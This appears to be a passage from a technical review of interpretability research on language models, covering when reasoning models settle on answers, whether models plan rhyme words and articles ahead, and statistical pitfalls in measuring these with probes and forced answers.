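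When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe stayed above 90% for the same option throughout. The probe changed in another run, where the question was what a line of code prints in Python 3. It first rose to 90% for an answer that fits the older Python 2. At step 38, the reasoning turned to the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. The probe's high reading before step 38 therefore did not predict R1's final answer.

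### A forced answer after every sentence

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning and recorded each change of answer. They tested several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS 20B on four kinds of task: multiple-choice questions, maths problems with short numeric answers, writing a search query, and choosing one tool from a list. These are the results for Qwen3-4B before and after the researchers smoothed out brief reversals in its answers.

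| Task | Answer never changed | Never changed, smoothed | Average number of changes | Average number of changes, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 23.5% | 7.15 | 1.64 |
| Search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Choice of tool | 97.7% | 98.8% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

If the answer never changed, the model ended with the same answer it would have given without reasoning. This happened in nearly every run where the model chose a tool, which fits the early signals that Esakkiraja and colleagues found for tool calls. It was much rarer for numeric answers, which also depend far more on reasoning. Stopping Qwen3-4B before it wrote any reasoning lowered its accuracy by about 60 points on the numeric problems and 15 points on multiple choice.

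According to the paper's main figures, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Both figures seem to come from the smoothed answers. In the detailed results before smoothing, the answer changed in about 37% of queries, and roughly 550 tokens followed the last change.

The token average appears to leave out queries whose answer never changed, which understates how much the model writes after settling. But it also gives a lot of weight to about a dozen tool queries. These were the only ones out of 1,000 with any change after smoothing, yet their average of 856 tokens seems to count as much as each other task's average.

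Smoothing matters because forced answers fluctuate. Datta and colleagues count about three brief reversals per run on multiple-choice and numeric tasks, where the answer switches and returns within a few sentences. Their rule accepts a new answer only after it has appeared several times in a row. Suppose the rule requires three appearances, and the forced answers after each of ten sentences are A seven times, then B once, then A twice. The unsmoothed answer last changes at sentence nine, but the smoothed answer is A throughout.

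Ignoring brief reversals is reasonable because they may only reflect the last sentence before the cut. B. Zhou and colleagues found that one inserted sentence could swing the answer a model gives when made to stop reasoning, while its final answer hardly moved. But the rule can also hide a real change of mind in the last two sentences. If the ten answers are A eight times and then B twice, it removes the change to B, although the model is about to answer B.

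Datta and colleagues also tested harder benchmarks. On AIME 2026, a maths competition, 73% of answers were correct, and only 16% of the reasoning came after the answer last changed (before smoothing). On Humanity's Last Exam, only 5% were correct, but half the reasoning came after the last change, and in 39% of queries the answer never changed, perhaps because a model that cannot solve a problem keeps its first guess.

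Wrong answers can evidently settle early too. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about pictures, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In 33.8% of the errors on average, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead at every later check.

### Answers that settle late

GSM8K is a set of math word problems for schoolchildren, and is much easier for people than GPQA-Diamond. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had two Qwen 2.5 models reason through 200 GSM8K problems, stopping them after each step to ask for the answer.

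| Reasoning so far | Correct answers, 3B model | Correct answers, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None, question only | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| One step | 2% | 2% |
| Two steps | 14% | 8% |
| Three steps | 27% | 14% |
| Four steps | 24% | 16% |
| All of it | 56% | 49% |

The table counts correct answers, so it would not show a wrong answer that a model held from the start. But it is clear evidence against an early decision in the runs that ended correctly, because only about 4% of them gave the right answer after the first step. These small models had to write out the calculation to solve the problem.

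Readings near the end of a text should be treated with caution, because a small model forced to answer may mostly copy an answer already stated in the text. In another experiment, Garcia gave models correct working that ended with a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated the wrong answer in all 200 tests, while the 32B model did so in 1% of tests. Copying may explain part of the rise at the bottom of the table.

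In addition problems, a model can do worse with part of a written calculation than with none. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tests Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, at different stages of its training. On 100 sums with two- or four-digit numbers, two versions of the model got 98% and 99% right with no written working. They got only 17% to 22% right when they had to answer after receiving the first two-thirds of a written calculation, and 89% to 96% right when they received all of it.

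On sums with four or six digits, at most 19% of runs had settled on the correct answer halfway through the text, and at most 44% had done so after four-fifths of it. The low point in the middle may occur because a forced answer picks up a column total or carried digit from the half-finished calculation. It probably does not mean that the model lost the answer. Nearly all of the original calculations ended in the right answer, so an outcome forecast would probably have stayed high while the accuracy of forced answers fell sharply.

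The study also found the opposite mismatch, in which the answer was available but hard for probes to read. The model could usually produce the whole sum from the end of the prompt, but linear probes for the sum's digits at that point were right only about 23% of the time, slightly less often than always guessing the most common digit.

### A single sentence that changes the answer

Averages can rise smoothly even when each run changes abruptly, so it helps to look at individual runs. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning on maths, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS 20B's confidence in its answer usually rose in one big jump, typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest.

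They call the sentence with the biggest jump in confidence the commitment boundary. Confidence stayed high after it, even when the model went on to question and recheck the answer in writing. Runs in which the model was first confident of a different answer were more than twice as long as runs in which it wasn't. Separate runs on the same problem also tended to pass through the same earlier answers. Some of these may be intermediate results that the model gave when forced to answer, as in the addition problems.

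Gemma reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the task, and GPT-OSS after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasize difficulty.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers selected different runs. Scalena and colleagues left out every run in which the model was already right without reasoning, and kept only those in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. These rules make sense for studying how reasoning changes an answer, but they remove the kind of run that makes MMLU-Redux look so different from GPQA-Diamond. The results therefore show where in the reasoning the change happens when reasoning helps, but not how often a model has its answer from the start.

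To test whether the text after the boundary matters, the researchers altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning on AIME 2025 and forced the model to answer again. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered 20% of its numbers, 61% of the answers stayed the same. When they kept the whole text and altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% stayed the same. Altering half the numbers instead lowered these figures to 27% and 72%.

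The comparison is biased towards Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that the later text has little or no effect. In the second condition the whole earlier calculation was intact, and the correct answer probably still appeared in several places the model could have copied it from. Even so, 28% of answers changed when half of the later numbers were wrong, so the later text had some influence. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating it as useless, because they measured only its effect on a forced answer.

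### The same question with easier options

Benchmarks differ in subject, format and length of reasoning as well as difficulty. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) avoids these differences by changing only the wrong options. It studies Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that reasons without writing. Before answering, Huginn passes its activations through the same four layers many times, 30 in this study. Because it was trained with varying numbers of passes, a researcher can read off its answer after any pass without adding an instruction.

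Each of the 260 questions came in versions with plausible or obviously unrelated wrong options. When the wrong options were plausible, the model's probabilities took 54% more passes to level off. When none of the options was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out to the end. Comparing versions of the same question gives better evidence that difficulty itself delays settling than comparing benchmarks does.

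In 32% of cases with plausible options, the model favoured one option for at least three passes and then switched to another, which became its answer. When asked how starfish are classified, for example, it first favoured "fish" and then "echinoderm". The option it abandoned was usually the wrong one closest in meaning to the question, but it switched to the correct answer in only 52% of reversals. These reversals happen before the model writes its first word, so the passes are more like layers than stretches of text.

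### How much reasoning a model can skip

If an answer has settled, a program can stop the model and save the remaining tokens. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once a probe's confidence in one option reached a threshold, and took that option as the answer. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise when the model had reached its final answer. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether the current forced answer would match the final one.

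The last of these probes used only one token per sentence, although single-token probes had failed for Boppana and colleagues. The results probably differ because the probes had different targets. A general sign that the work is finished could be present at every sentence, even if the particular answer option is not.

| Study | Model and task | Reasoning tokens saved | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
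| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 68% | Kept 97% of the original |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 50% | Kept 97% of the original |
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 38% | Fell by 1.4 points |
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, numeric answer | 41% | Fell by 2.6 points |
| Scalena and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B, MATH-500 | 26% | Kept 98% of the original |
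| Scalena and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B, logic puzzles | 6% | Fell from 97% to 86% |

The headline figures in these papers need some care. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, which differ from the detailed results in the table. Datta and colleagues write that saving 1,000 tokens on numeric problems lowers accuracy by roughly 4% when one probe serves all tasks, but their appendix shows a loss of 19 points at 1,048 tokens. Scalena and colleagues report a 55% saving for Gemma on MATH-500, using a probe that never detected the boundary in a quarter of runs and stopped too early in another 16%.

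### What difficulty, size and measurement explain

Task difficulty explains much of how early an answer becomes available, if "difficult" means that the model has to write to get the answer right. Low accuracy is a poor measure of this difficulty because a model may stick with a wrong guess. Difficulty for people is also a poor measure, as the school problems show. Even the need to write does not fully determine when an answer settles. Olmo could do its sums without writing anything, but its forced answers were unstable until near the end. On GPQA-Diamond, R1's text revealed its answer about as early as the probe did, yet R1 could skip half of its reasoning with little loss of accuracy.

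The evidence on model size is weaker. Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models trained on R1's outputs. On MMLU-Redux, the probe's average accuracy over the whole text rose from 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 88% for R1. But the same questions are harder for smaller models, so difficulty may again explain the difference. Most of the increase came below 14 billion parameters, and at 14 and 32 billion the probes worked in some layers and failed in others, perhaps because of unstable training.

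Datta and colleagues found no consistent trend between a model's size and when it reached the boundary. Gemma 4 26B and GPT-OSS 20B are similar in total size but reached it at very different points, so training probably matters more than size within this range. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that the link between the model's internal preference and the point where the answer appears in the text was looser at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. That would make a larger model's text a less reliable guide to when it settled, but it doesn't show that the larger model settled earlier.

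The method of measurement can change the result as much as the task does. On the same runs of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models that learned from R1, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning while the probe became more accurate. Boppana and colleagues suspect that cutting the reasoning off abruptly makes the model answer from whatever it was working on at that moment. Smoothing also changes the result. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on numeric problems, it raises the share of reasoning written after the last change of answer from 51% to 70%.

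## Plans for words not yet written

A model writing a rhyming couplet has to end the second line with a word that rhymes and makes sense, and it can't change words it has already written. It might choose the rhyme before starting the line and then choose words that lead to it, or it might look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. To find out which, researchers examine the model's activations at the start of the line.

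### What counts as a plan

An activation may correlate with a later word without representing it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and continues the pattern. A probe could predict many later numbers, but the model needs only the last number to work out the next. An activation may also represent the later word, meaning that the model has already computed something that stands for it. This representation is a plan only if it helps produce the later word and shapes the words leading up to it.

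Hanna and Ameisen turn this into two conditions. Suppose a model has read n tokens and already represents a word t. The representation is a plan if

1. it causes the model to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1 (forward planning), and
2. it causes the model to write words before t that make t fit (backward planning).

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would have written "is" anyway, so the representation may affect "Austin" but not the word before it. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the noun that follows, so a model that reliably chooses correctly has probably anticipated the noun.

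Neither condition requires the plan to be final. A model could write towards one rhyme for half a line and then switch to another.

### Predicting later words without a plan

In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues predicted later tokens from a model's activations, though they did not call this planning. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) gives two possible reasons why such predictions work. In "pre-caching", the model computes something now because it will be useful later. In "breadcrumbs", what the model computes for the next token also happens to help with later ones. As an example of breadcrumbs, a model that reads "The chef put the cake in the" may represent a kitchen scene to predict "oven", and the same information makes "minutes" more likely a few words later. Choosing "rabbit" as a rhyme before the line has begun would be pre-caching, because it hardly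 helps predict the line's first word.

"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tested whether models do pre-caching, which means computing information at one token because it will help predict later ones. The test used myopic training, which does not reward a model for preparing for later tokens. The results suggested that small models like GPT-2 do little pre-caching and that larger models do more.

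*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. At every distance, the probes relied less on pre-cached features than on features that directly helped predict the next token. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for ordinary text, but most ordinary words need no plan, so the average could easily hide occasional plans.

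Neuroscientists face the same problem when they study people listening to stories. In earlier experiments, researchers used a numerical description of a word to predict a listener's brain activity up to two seconds before the word began. The predictions were better for words that were easy to guess from context. Both findings seemed to show that the brain activates a word before the listener hears it.

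In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with recordings of three people who each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They represented each word as a list of numbers and trained a linear model to predict brain activity from that list at every moment from two seconds before the word to two seconds after. They found both results again. The model could predict brain activity before the word even when the numbers were random and only identified the word.

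The researchers then replaced the brain recordings with measurements of the speech itself, such as its energy in eight frequency bands. Both findings appeared again, even though sound cannot anticipate a word. This happens because certain words tend to occur together. "Sherlock" often comes just before "Holmes", so a linear model given "Holmes" can learn to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", or the sound of "Sherlock".

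This correlation is hard to remove. Schönmann and colleagues took each word's numbers and subtracted everything a linear model could predict from the previous word. The corrected numbers still predicted the earlier sound, because the word could still be identified from them and the sound still contained the correlation. In a second set of recordings, of computer-generated speech, the advantage for predictable words was missing from both the sound and the brain activity, as one would expect if the stimulus explained both. The researchers do not conclude that the brain makes no predictions, since reading times and other evidence suggest that it does.

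*Reassessing prediction in the brain* reports that brain activity before and after people hear a word does not share a stable code. One reviewer objected that the brain might represent an expected word in a different form. The researchers replied that information about the next word did not improve their predictions of brain activity until people had heard that word. The objection also matters for language models, because a plan for a rhyme might represent a sound and not yet a particular word.

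The same correlation can make results from future-token probes misleading. An activation at "Sherlock" identifies "Sherlock", and from that a probe trained on detective stories can predict "Holmes" even if the model has computed nothing about "Holmes". More powerful probes may make the problem worse because they can pick up subtler correlations, as Schönmann and colleagues warn about programs that decode upcoming words from brain activity. For a language model, a fixed list of numbers for each word would be a control comparable to the sound recording, and would serve the same purpose as a classifier trained on the text alone.

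### "Rabbit" and "habit"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To study how the model arrived at "rabbit", the researchers trained a substitute network of 30 million features that approximately reproduces the model's computations. A feature is a unit that ideally responds to one recognisable concept, such as rabbits or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers traced which features contributed to each word, then checked the results by changing activations in the original model.

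The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The final "it" of the first line had activated features for the rhyming sound, and these had activated the features for the two candidate words. They had expected the model to improvise, choosing a word to fit both the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the end of the second line.

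When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and injected one for "green", repeating this at one token after another. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. If the injection had made "green" more likely wherever they applied it, the location should not have mattered.

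To test the second condition, the researchers traced what led to the word "like". The "rabbit" features at the line break had promoted features for comparisons, which led to "like a starving rabbit". When "rabbit" was suppressed, the model built the line differently, in a way that suited "habit". In this poem, then, the representation meets both conditions for a plan. But the model had not yet decided on one word, because it represented both candidates at the line break.

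Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the substitute network may have lacked the right features. In a separate experiment, they injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model had originally continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme with "light".

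The 70% measures how readily the model writes towards a word that someone else has supplied, not how often it chooses one itself. The figure may also be too high, since one line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". The researchers say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their case studies come from those successes.

### Readable rhymes and used rhymes

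Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for rhyme plans in 14 open models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on another 200. Each probe used the activation at one token, such as the line break, to predict the rhyme word that the model went on to write. That word came an average of eight tokens after the line break.

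Probes trained as a control to predict later tokens in ordinary text became less accurate with distance, and at eight tokens they did no better than a prediction based on word frequencies alone. The probes for rhyme words did far better at about the same distance. Activations therefore do not generally reveal the word eight tokens ahead.

This control leaves another explanation open, because ordinary text does not have to rhyme. If a first line ends in "fright", the second will often end in "night", so a probe can learn to predict "night" by detecting "fright". A classifier given only the last word of the first line would be a closer comparison. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the activation at the line break may have picked up the rhyme through attention without the model ever using it from that position.

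To test whether the model uses it, they prepared pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first line ended in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other, and the second line of both began with "and hoped that". They copied the activations at the line break from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and let the model finish the second line. If the line now rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear", the copied activations had carried the rhyme. They repeated the test with the activations at the last word of the first line. The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when they copied all layers at once, using five pairs of prompts and 20 attempts per pair.

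| Model | Copied at the last word of the first line | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the line break. In the others, copying at the line break produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time, even though probes could also detect the rhyme there in the largest Qwen and Llama models. When the researchers copied one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B, the influence of the last word dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62, while the influence of the line break rose. Five attention heads, each of which carries out part of the attention step, accounted for most of this transfer.

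A model with a figure near zero at the line break may still plan, since it can look back at "fright" at any time and choose its rhyme later in the line. The high figures in the middle column do not show a plan. Copying the activations for "fear" over those for "fright" is much like changing the word in the poem, and a model that improvised at the end would also rhyme with the new word. Even for Gemma 3 27B, the result meets only the first condition, because Ma and Rui counted only the final rhyme and did not measure whether the words before it had changed to suit it.

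Five pairs is also a very small sample, and the success rate for individual pairs at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90%. However, a steering experiment with ten rhyme sounds and many more prompts confirmed the contrast between Gemma 3 27B and the largest models of the other two families.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, did examine the words before the rhyme. They steered at a single token in 23 open models (1 to 32 billion parameters), using the difference between the average activations for two rhyme sounds. In one example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards words that rhyme with "light".

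Maar and colleagues then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply a new last word. After "bathed in a golden", "light" is a natural choice even without knowing that the line has to rhyme. For lines written without steering, all the models supplied a word with the intended rhyme sound more often than chance, and for steered lines they supplied the new sound at a similar rate. Maar and colleagues conclude that models with 1 billion or more parameters plan.

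Such plans may cover only a few words. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads mainly carried the rhyme into the second line, and they usually influenced the text only towards the end. A model could pass the deletion test whether it selects "light" at the line break or just before writing "golden". Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, which fits Ma and Rui's finding.

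### Whether planning grows with model size

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences like the one about the accountant. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In a similar task about how many dogs were left, models below 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", so a missing answer does not fully explain the smaller models' errors.

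The researchers identified features for the upcoming noun and changed them. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in cases where a model had correctly chosen it. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where a model had failed to choose it, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed. This suggests that the feature for "accountant" works partly through intermediate features that promote the right article, rather than only by resembling "an" in the activations.

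This is good evidence of planning one word ahead. The results for couplets were weaker. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, and steering it at the end of the first line produced the chosen new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model complete them. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both sets of lines, so the earlier words in the steered lines had done little to make that rhyme more likely. In a small minority of couplets, they found features for a specific word a little before it appeared, such as "night" before "in the night".

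Hanna and Ameisen place the beginnings of planning at 4 to 8 billion parameters, while Maar and colleagues place them at 1 billion. They disagree partly because they used different criteria for planning. Maar and colleagues looked for any shift in the expected direction when they steered a model towards a noun, and in a question-answering task this steering also changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models reliably chose the right article without steering.

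Both studies found stronger signs of planning in larger models, and Ma and Rui's probes also identified the rhyme more accurately in the largest model of each family. But larger models also rhyme better, and Maar and colleagues found that all their measures of planning rose with rhyming ability, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. Size also doesn't explain which models use the line break, since Gemma 2 9B does and Llama 3.1 70B does not. The training or design of the Gemma models probably matters too.

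Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on a model to plan than ordinary training does. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token of an existing text and then receives the correct one, whatever it predicted. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake has no further consequences. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own replies has to continue from its mistakes.

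How far ahead a model's activations carry information also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial tasks and measured how much their activations revealed about later tokens. In text generated by grammar rules, the activations were informative mainly about the next few tokens. In path-finding tasks, they were informative much further ahead. This measure captures only correlation, so it cannot distinguish planning from breadcrumbs, meaning information computed for the next token that also happens to help predict later ones.

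### Concepts that appear before the output

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, introduces a way to list the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later. Like the logit lens, the new method, called the Jacobian lens, converts a middle-layer activation into token scores, but it first multiplies the activation h by a matrix J:

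lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here W converts a last-layer activation into token scores, norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. J describes how a small change to an activation at this layer changes the last-layer activations at the same token and all later tokens. The researchers averaged these effects over 1,000 texts, so the lens shows what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output.

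The researchers applied the lens to a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning", the word before the rhyme, is evidence of backward planning. However, they made the replacement at every token, so the example does not show that the representation at the start of the line caused the change.

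Much of the paper concerns concepts that appear early in the layers rather than early in the text. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =". The lens showed 21, 42 and then the answer, 49, at successively higher layers. In another, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such replacements produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

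These results are good evidence that the models use the intermediate concepts, but not that they commit early to a later word.

The experiments also show that a concept can be readable without being used for the task. The researchers gave a model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language and output "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so, even though the lens had shown "Spanish" about as often in this task as in the others.

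When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place. This requires keeping track of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing them changed the answer. The lens can also miss concepts that take more than one token to write. The model may therefore have a plan even if no planned word appears in the lens.

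*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper, reports that removing the most active of these word-linked representations made a model rhyme worse than a much smaller, intact model. Multi-step reasoning and summarizing also got much worse, so the drop in rhyming may reflect a broader loss of ability, not only the loss of planned words.

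## Noise, averaging and selection by outcome

Suppose a model answers a question in three steps. At each step it draws A or B with equal probability, and at the end it answers with the letter it drew more often. An observer who knows this procedure can compute an exact outcome forecast, which is the probability that the final answer will be A given the draws so far. If the first draw is A, the answer will be A unless both remaining draws are B, so the forecast is 0.75.

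There are eight equally likely runs, and four of them end in A.

| Run | Forecast of A at the start | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| A, A, B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B, A, A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average of these four runs | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Average of all eight runs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

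If a researcher averages the forecast over only the runs that ended in A, it climbs steadily from the first step, as if a preference for A were building up. The average over all eight runs stays constant. The climb appears because the first average leaves out runs such as A, B, B, where the forecast also rose to 0.75 after the first step but then fell to 0.

An observer who always predicts the letter drawn first will be right in 75% of runs, and nobody could do better at that point. Yet the first step never fixes the answer. The second step does so in half the runs, and the third step in the other half.

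Before the first step, no observer can do better than 50%, so random steps like these can't explain the almost perfect predictions that Cox and colleagues made at the end of the prompt on two tasks. But random steps can easily produce moderate accuracy partway through the reasoning, followed by a steady rise.

### The average over runs with a known ending

After one step, about 500 of 1,000 runs of the same example have a forecast of 0.75, and 375 of those will end in A. The other 500 have a forecast of 0.25, and 125 of those will. Among the 500 runs that end in A, the average forecast is (375 × 0.75 + 125 × 0.25) / 500 = 0.625.

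A run with forecast p has a probability p of ending in A, so it counts with weight p in this average. If E stands for the average over all runs, the general rule is:

average forecast among runs that end in A = E[p²] / E[p]

E[p²] equals the square of E[p] plus the variance of p, so the result is also E[p] + variance / E[p]. This is higher than E[p], the average over all runs, whenever the forecasts differ between runs. As the runs continue, their forecasts spread towards 0 and 1 and the variance never shrinks, so the curve for runs that end in A cannot fall.

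Combining several questions also raises the start of the curve. If the forecast of "yes" at the end of the prompt is 0.9 for one question and 0.1 for another, the runs that end in "yes" have an average starting forecast of 0.82.

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this rule for runs that end in the correct answer. In these runs, the average chance of success never falls from one token to the next. They say this reflects the intuition that a model accumulates evidence as it reasons. But the average would also never fall if the model ignored its reasoning and guessed at the end, so the theorem is not evidence for one account over the other.

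Individual runs looked quite different from the average. Bachmann and colleagues tested six models on problems from AIME 2024 and kept correct runs on problems that a model did not always solve. By their measure, the chance of success rose consistently in only 15% to 45% of these runs, depending on the model. In the model with the most setbacks, 41% of runs included a sharp drop, typically where the model pursued an unproductive idea. Their theorem is about the average, so it allows the chance of success to fall in any single run, although they describe the erratic curves as at odds with it.

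### Why an exact forecast has no predictable trend

If a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 60% today but already expects to say 70% tomorrow, today's forecast is too low. An exact forecast has no predictable drift, because its present value equals the average of its possible next values, weighted by their probabilities:

p(now) = sum over possible next steps s of P(s) × p(after s)

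After one A in the three-step example, the next forecast is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5. The average of these is 0.75, which is the present forecast. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. It can change a lot in a single step, but its expected change is always zero.

Researchers can use this to check a probe. If its probability of "yes", averaged over every run, rises during the reasoning, the probe is not an exact forecast. An exact forecast also can't become worse at telling outcomes apart as the text grows, because the longer text contains the shorter one. The early dip in AUC that Esakkiraja and colleagues found therefore reflects what their probes could read at those tokens and doesn't mean the outcome had become less certain.

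Zhou and colleagues use the martingale property to work out when a model should stop reasoning. They compare the probability that the stop-now answer is correct with the forecast that the final answer will be correct:

stop-now probability − forecast = −(expected change in the stop-now probability by the end)

The equation holds because the stop-now answer and the final answer are the same at the end of a run. In their hypothetical run with a 75% stop-now probability and a 50% forecast, the stop-now probability must fall by 25 points on average before the end, and stopping immediately would avoid that loss. The forecast has no predictable drift whether further reasoning improves or damages the answer, so a steady forecast is not evidence that the remaining reasoning has no effect.

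The researchers restarted a 1.5-billion-parameter model four times from each of the 379 points where it had first given a correct answer when made to stop and answer immediately. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

The losses came mainly from a few problems. Twelve of the 379 original runs ended in a wrong answer. When the researchers restarted the model from the same 12 points, 47.9% of the new runs ended correctly, compared with 98.0% from the other points. On average, then, the model was about as likely to end with the correct answer from those 12 points as with a wrong one, though someone who saw only the original runs might think it was already bound to lose the correct answer.

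### Runs that finish early

A sample can also change because runs finish and drop out of it. Researchers often plot accuracy against reasoning length by forcing an answer from every run still in progress. Suppose four runs are in progress and three give the correct answer. If two of those three then finish, accuracy among runs in progress falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

Zhou and colleagues split such changes into two parts. The first is the change in the answers of runs still going at the later point. The second is the change in the mix caused by runs that finished in between. The table shows both parts, in percentage points, as reasoning grew from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. Most rows use the harder levels of MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems.

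| Model | Problems | Total change in accuracy among unfinished runs | Change within runs | Change in which runs remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | MATH-500 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | MATH-500 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | MATH-500 | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | MATH-500 | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | MATH-500 | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
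| Qwen3.5 2B | MATH-500 | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |

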